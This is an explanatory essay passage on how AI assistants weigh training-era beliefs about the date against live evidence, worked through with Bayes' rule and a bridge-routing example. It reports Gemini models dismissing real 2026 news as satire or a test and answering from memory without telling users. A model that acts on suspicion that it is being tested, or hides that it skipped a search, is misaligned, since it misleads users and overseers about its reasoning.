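Search doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from early 2026 on the forum LessWrong, describes Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning as it read genuine news. The model wrote that reports from 2026 suggested "alternate reality or satire", and it took the date in its prompt as further evidence of a test. It still nearly always reached a reasonable answer. According to *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the model also treated a nonfiction newsletter about 2025 as fiction while editing it.

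Bayes' rule suggests how a model could go wrong in this way. Suppose training leads a model to assign only a 1% probability to the year being 2026. Suppose also that it is certain to see an apparent news report from 2026 if the year is 2026, and has a 5% chance of seeing one in any other year, as fiction or as part of a test. After reading a genuine report, the model should still put the probability of 2026 at only 17%. The error is in the prior, which reflects when people wrote the training data, even though developers keep models in service long after training ends. With a prior of 50%, the same report would raise the probability to 95%.

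Some suspicion is reasonable, because developers run tests with invented dates and attackers can plant false pages. The suspicion becomes dangerous if the assistant dismisses a report of the collapse as fiction and sends the driver to the bridge. These cases are anecdotes, mostly about one company's models, and people are more likely to post a comical argument than an ordinary answer. Newer models may behave differently.

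An assistant may also fail to search. The AI Downside's *Gemini Often Won't Search the Web* (2026), a critical blog post from August, says that Google's software decides for each question whether Gemini gets its search tool, and that Gemini often answers from memory without telling the user. The post relies on a leaked prompt, forum reports and user tests, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. If the post is right, making the model better at allowing for the date wouldn't be enough, because it could identify a question that needs a search and still have no search tool.

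### Memory, an undated page and a live reading

Suppose the assistant does search and finds an undated page that describes the bridge as open. This is very weak evidence that the bridge is still open. Perhaps 90% of the pages about the bridge were written before the collapse, so the assistant would probably find such a page whether or not the bridge was still there.

A page that reports the collapse is much stronger evidence, because people would write it while the bridge was standing only by mistake or as a hoax. Suppose a search finds such a page 10% of the time if the bridge has fallen, and once in 100,000 times if it hasn't. Finding one raises the chance of a collapse from 0.03% to about 75%. An undated page is therefore stronger evidence when it reports a change than when it agrees with memory.

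The assistant should usually trust the clock over its own sense of the year. Its training data run to June 2025, so it can safely reject a clock that shows 1970, but it has no grounds to reject one that shows December 2026.

| Conflict | Which should usually win | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Memory has the bridge open and an undated page reports a collapse | The page | The page may describe an earlier collapse, after which a crew rebuilt the bridge |
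| Memory has the bridge closed and an undated page gives directions across it | Memory, until a live source settles it | The page mentions the reopening |
| An undated page has the bridge open and the road authority lists it as closed | The road authority | The notice has expired or concerns another bridge |
| Memory has the bridge closed and live traffic is crossing it | Live traffic | The software may have placed cars from a nearby road on the bridge |

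Missing data in a live source can be misleading, though. If the road authority lists no closure, the bridge may be open, or nobody may have filed a notice. An open bridge may also show no traffic at night because the road is quiet. Cars that crossed in the last ten minutes are far better evidence that the bridge is open than a missing closure notice.

With no live source, the assistant could route the driver around the bridge. But a ten-minute detour takes 300 times as long as a two-second search, so it is justified only if the chance that the bridge has gone is at least about 0.03%, compared with one in a million for the search. That is roughly the actual chance, so the detour is hardly better or worse than the direct route. It would take less time to give the direct route, name the bridge, and tell the driver that the assistant's information about it dates from June 2025 at the latest.
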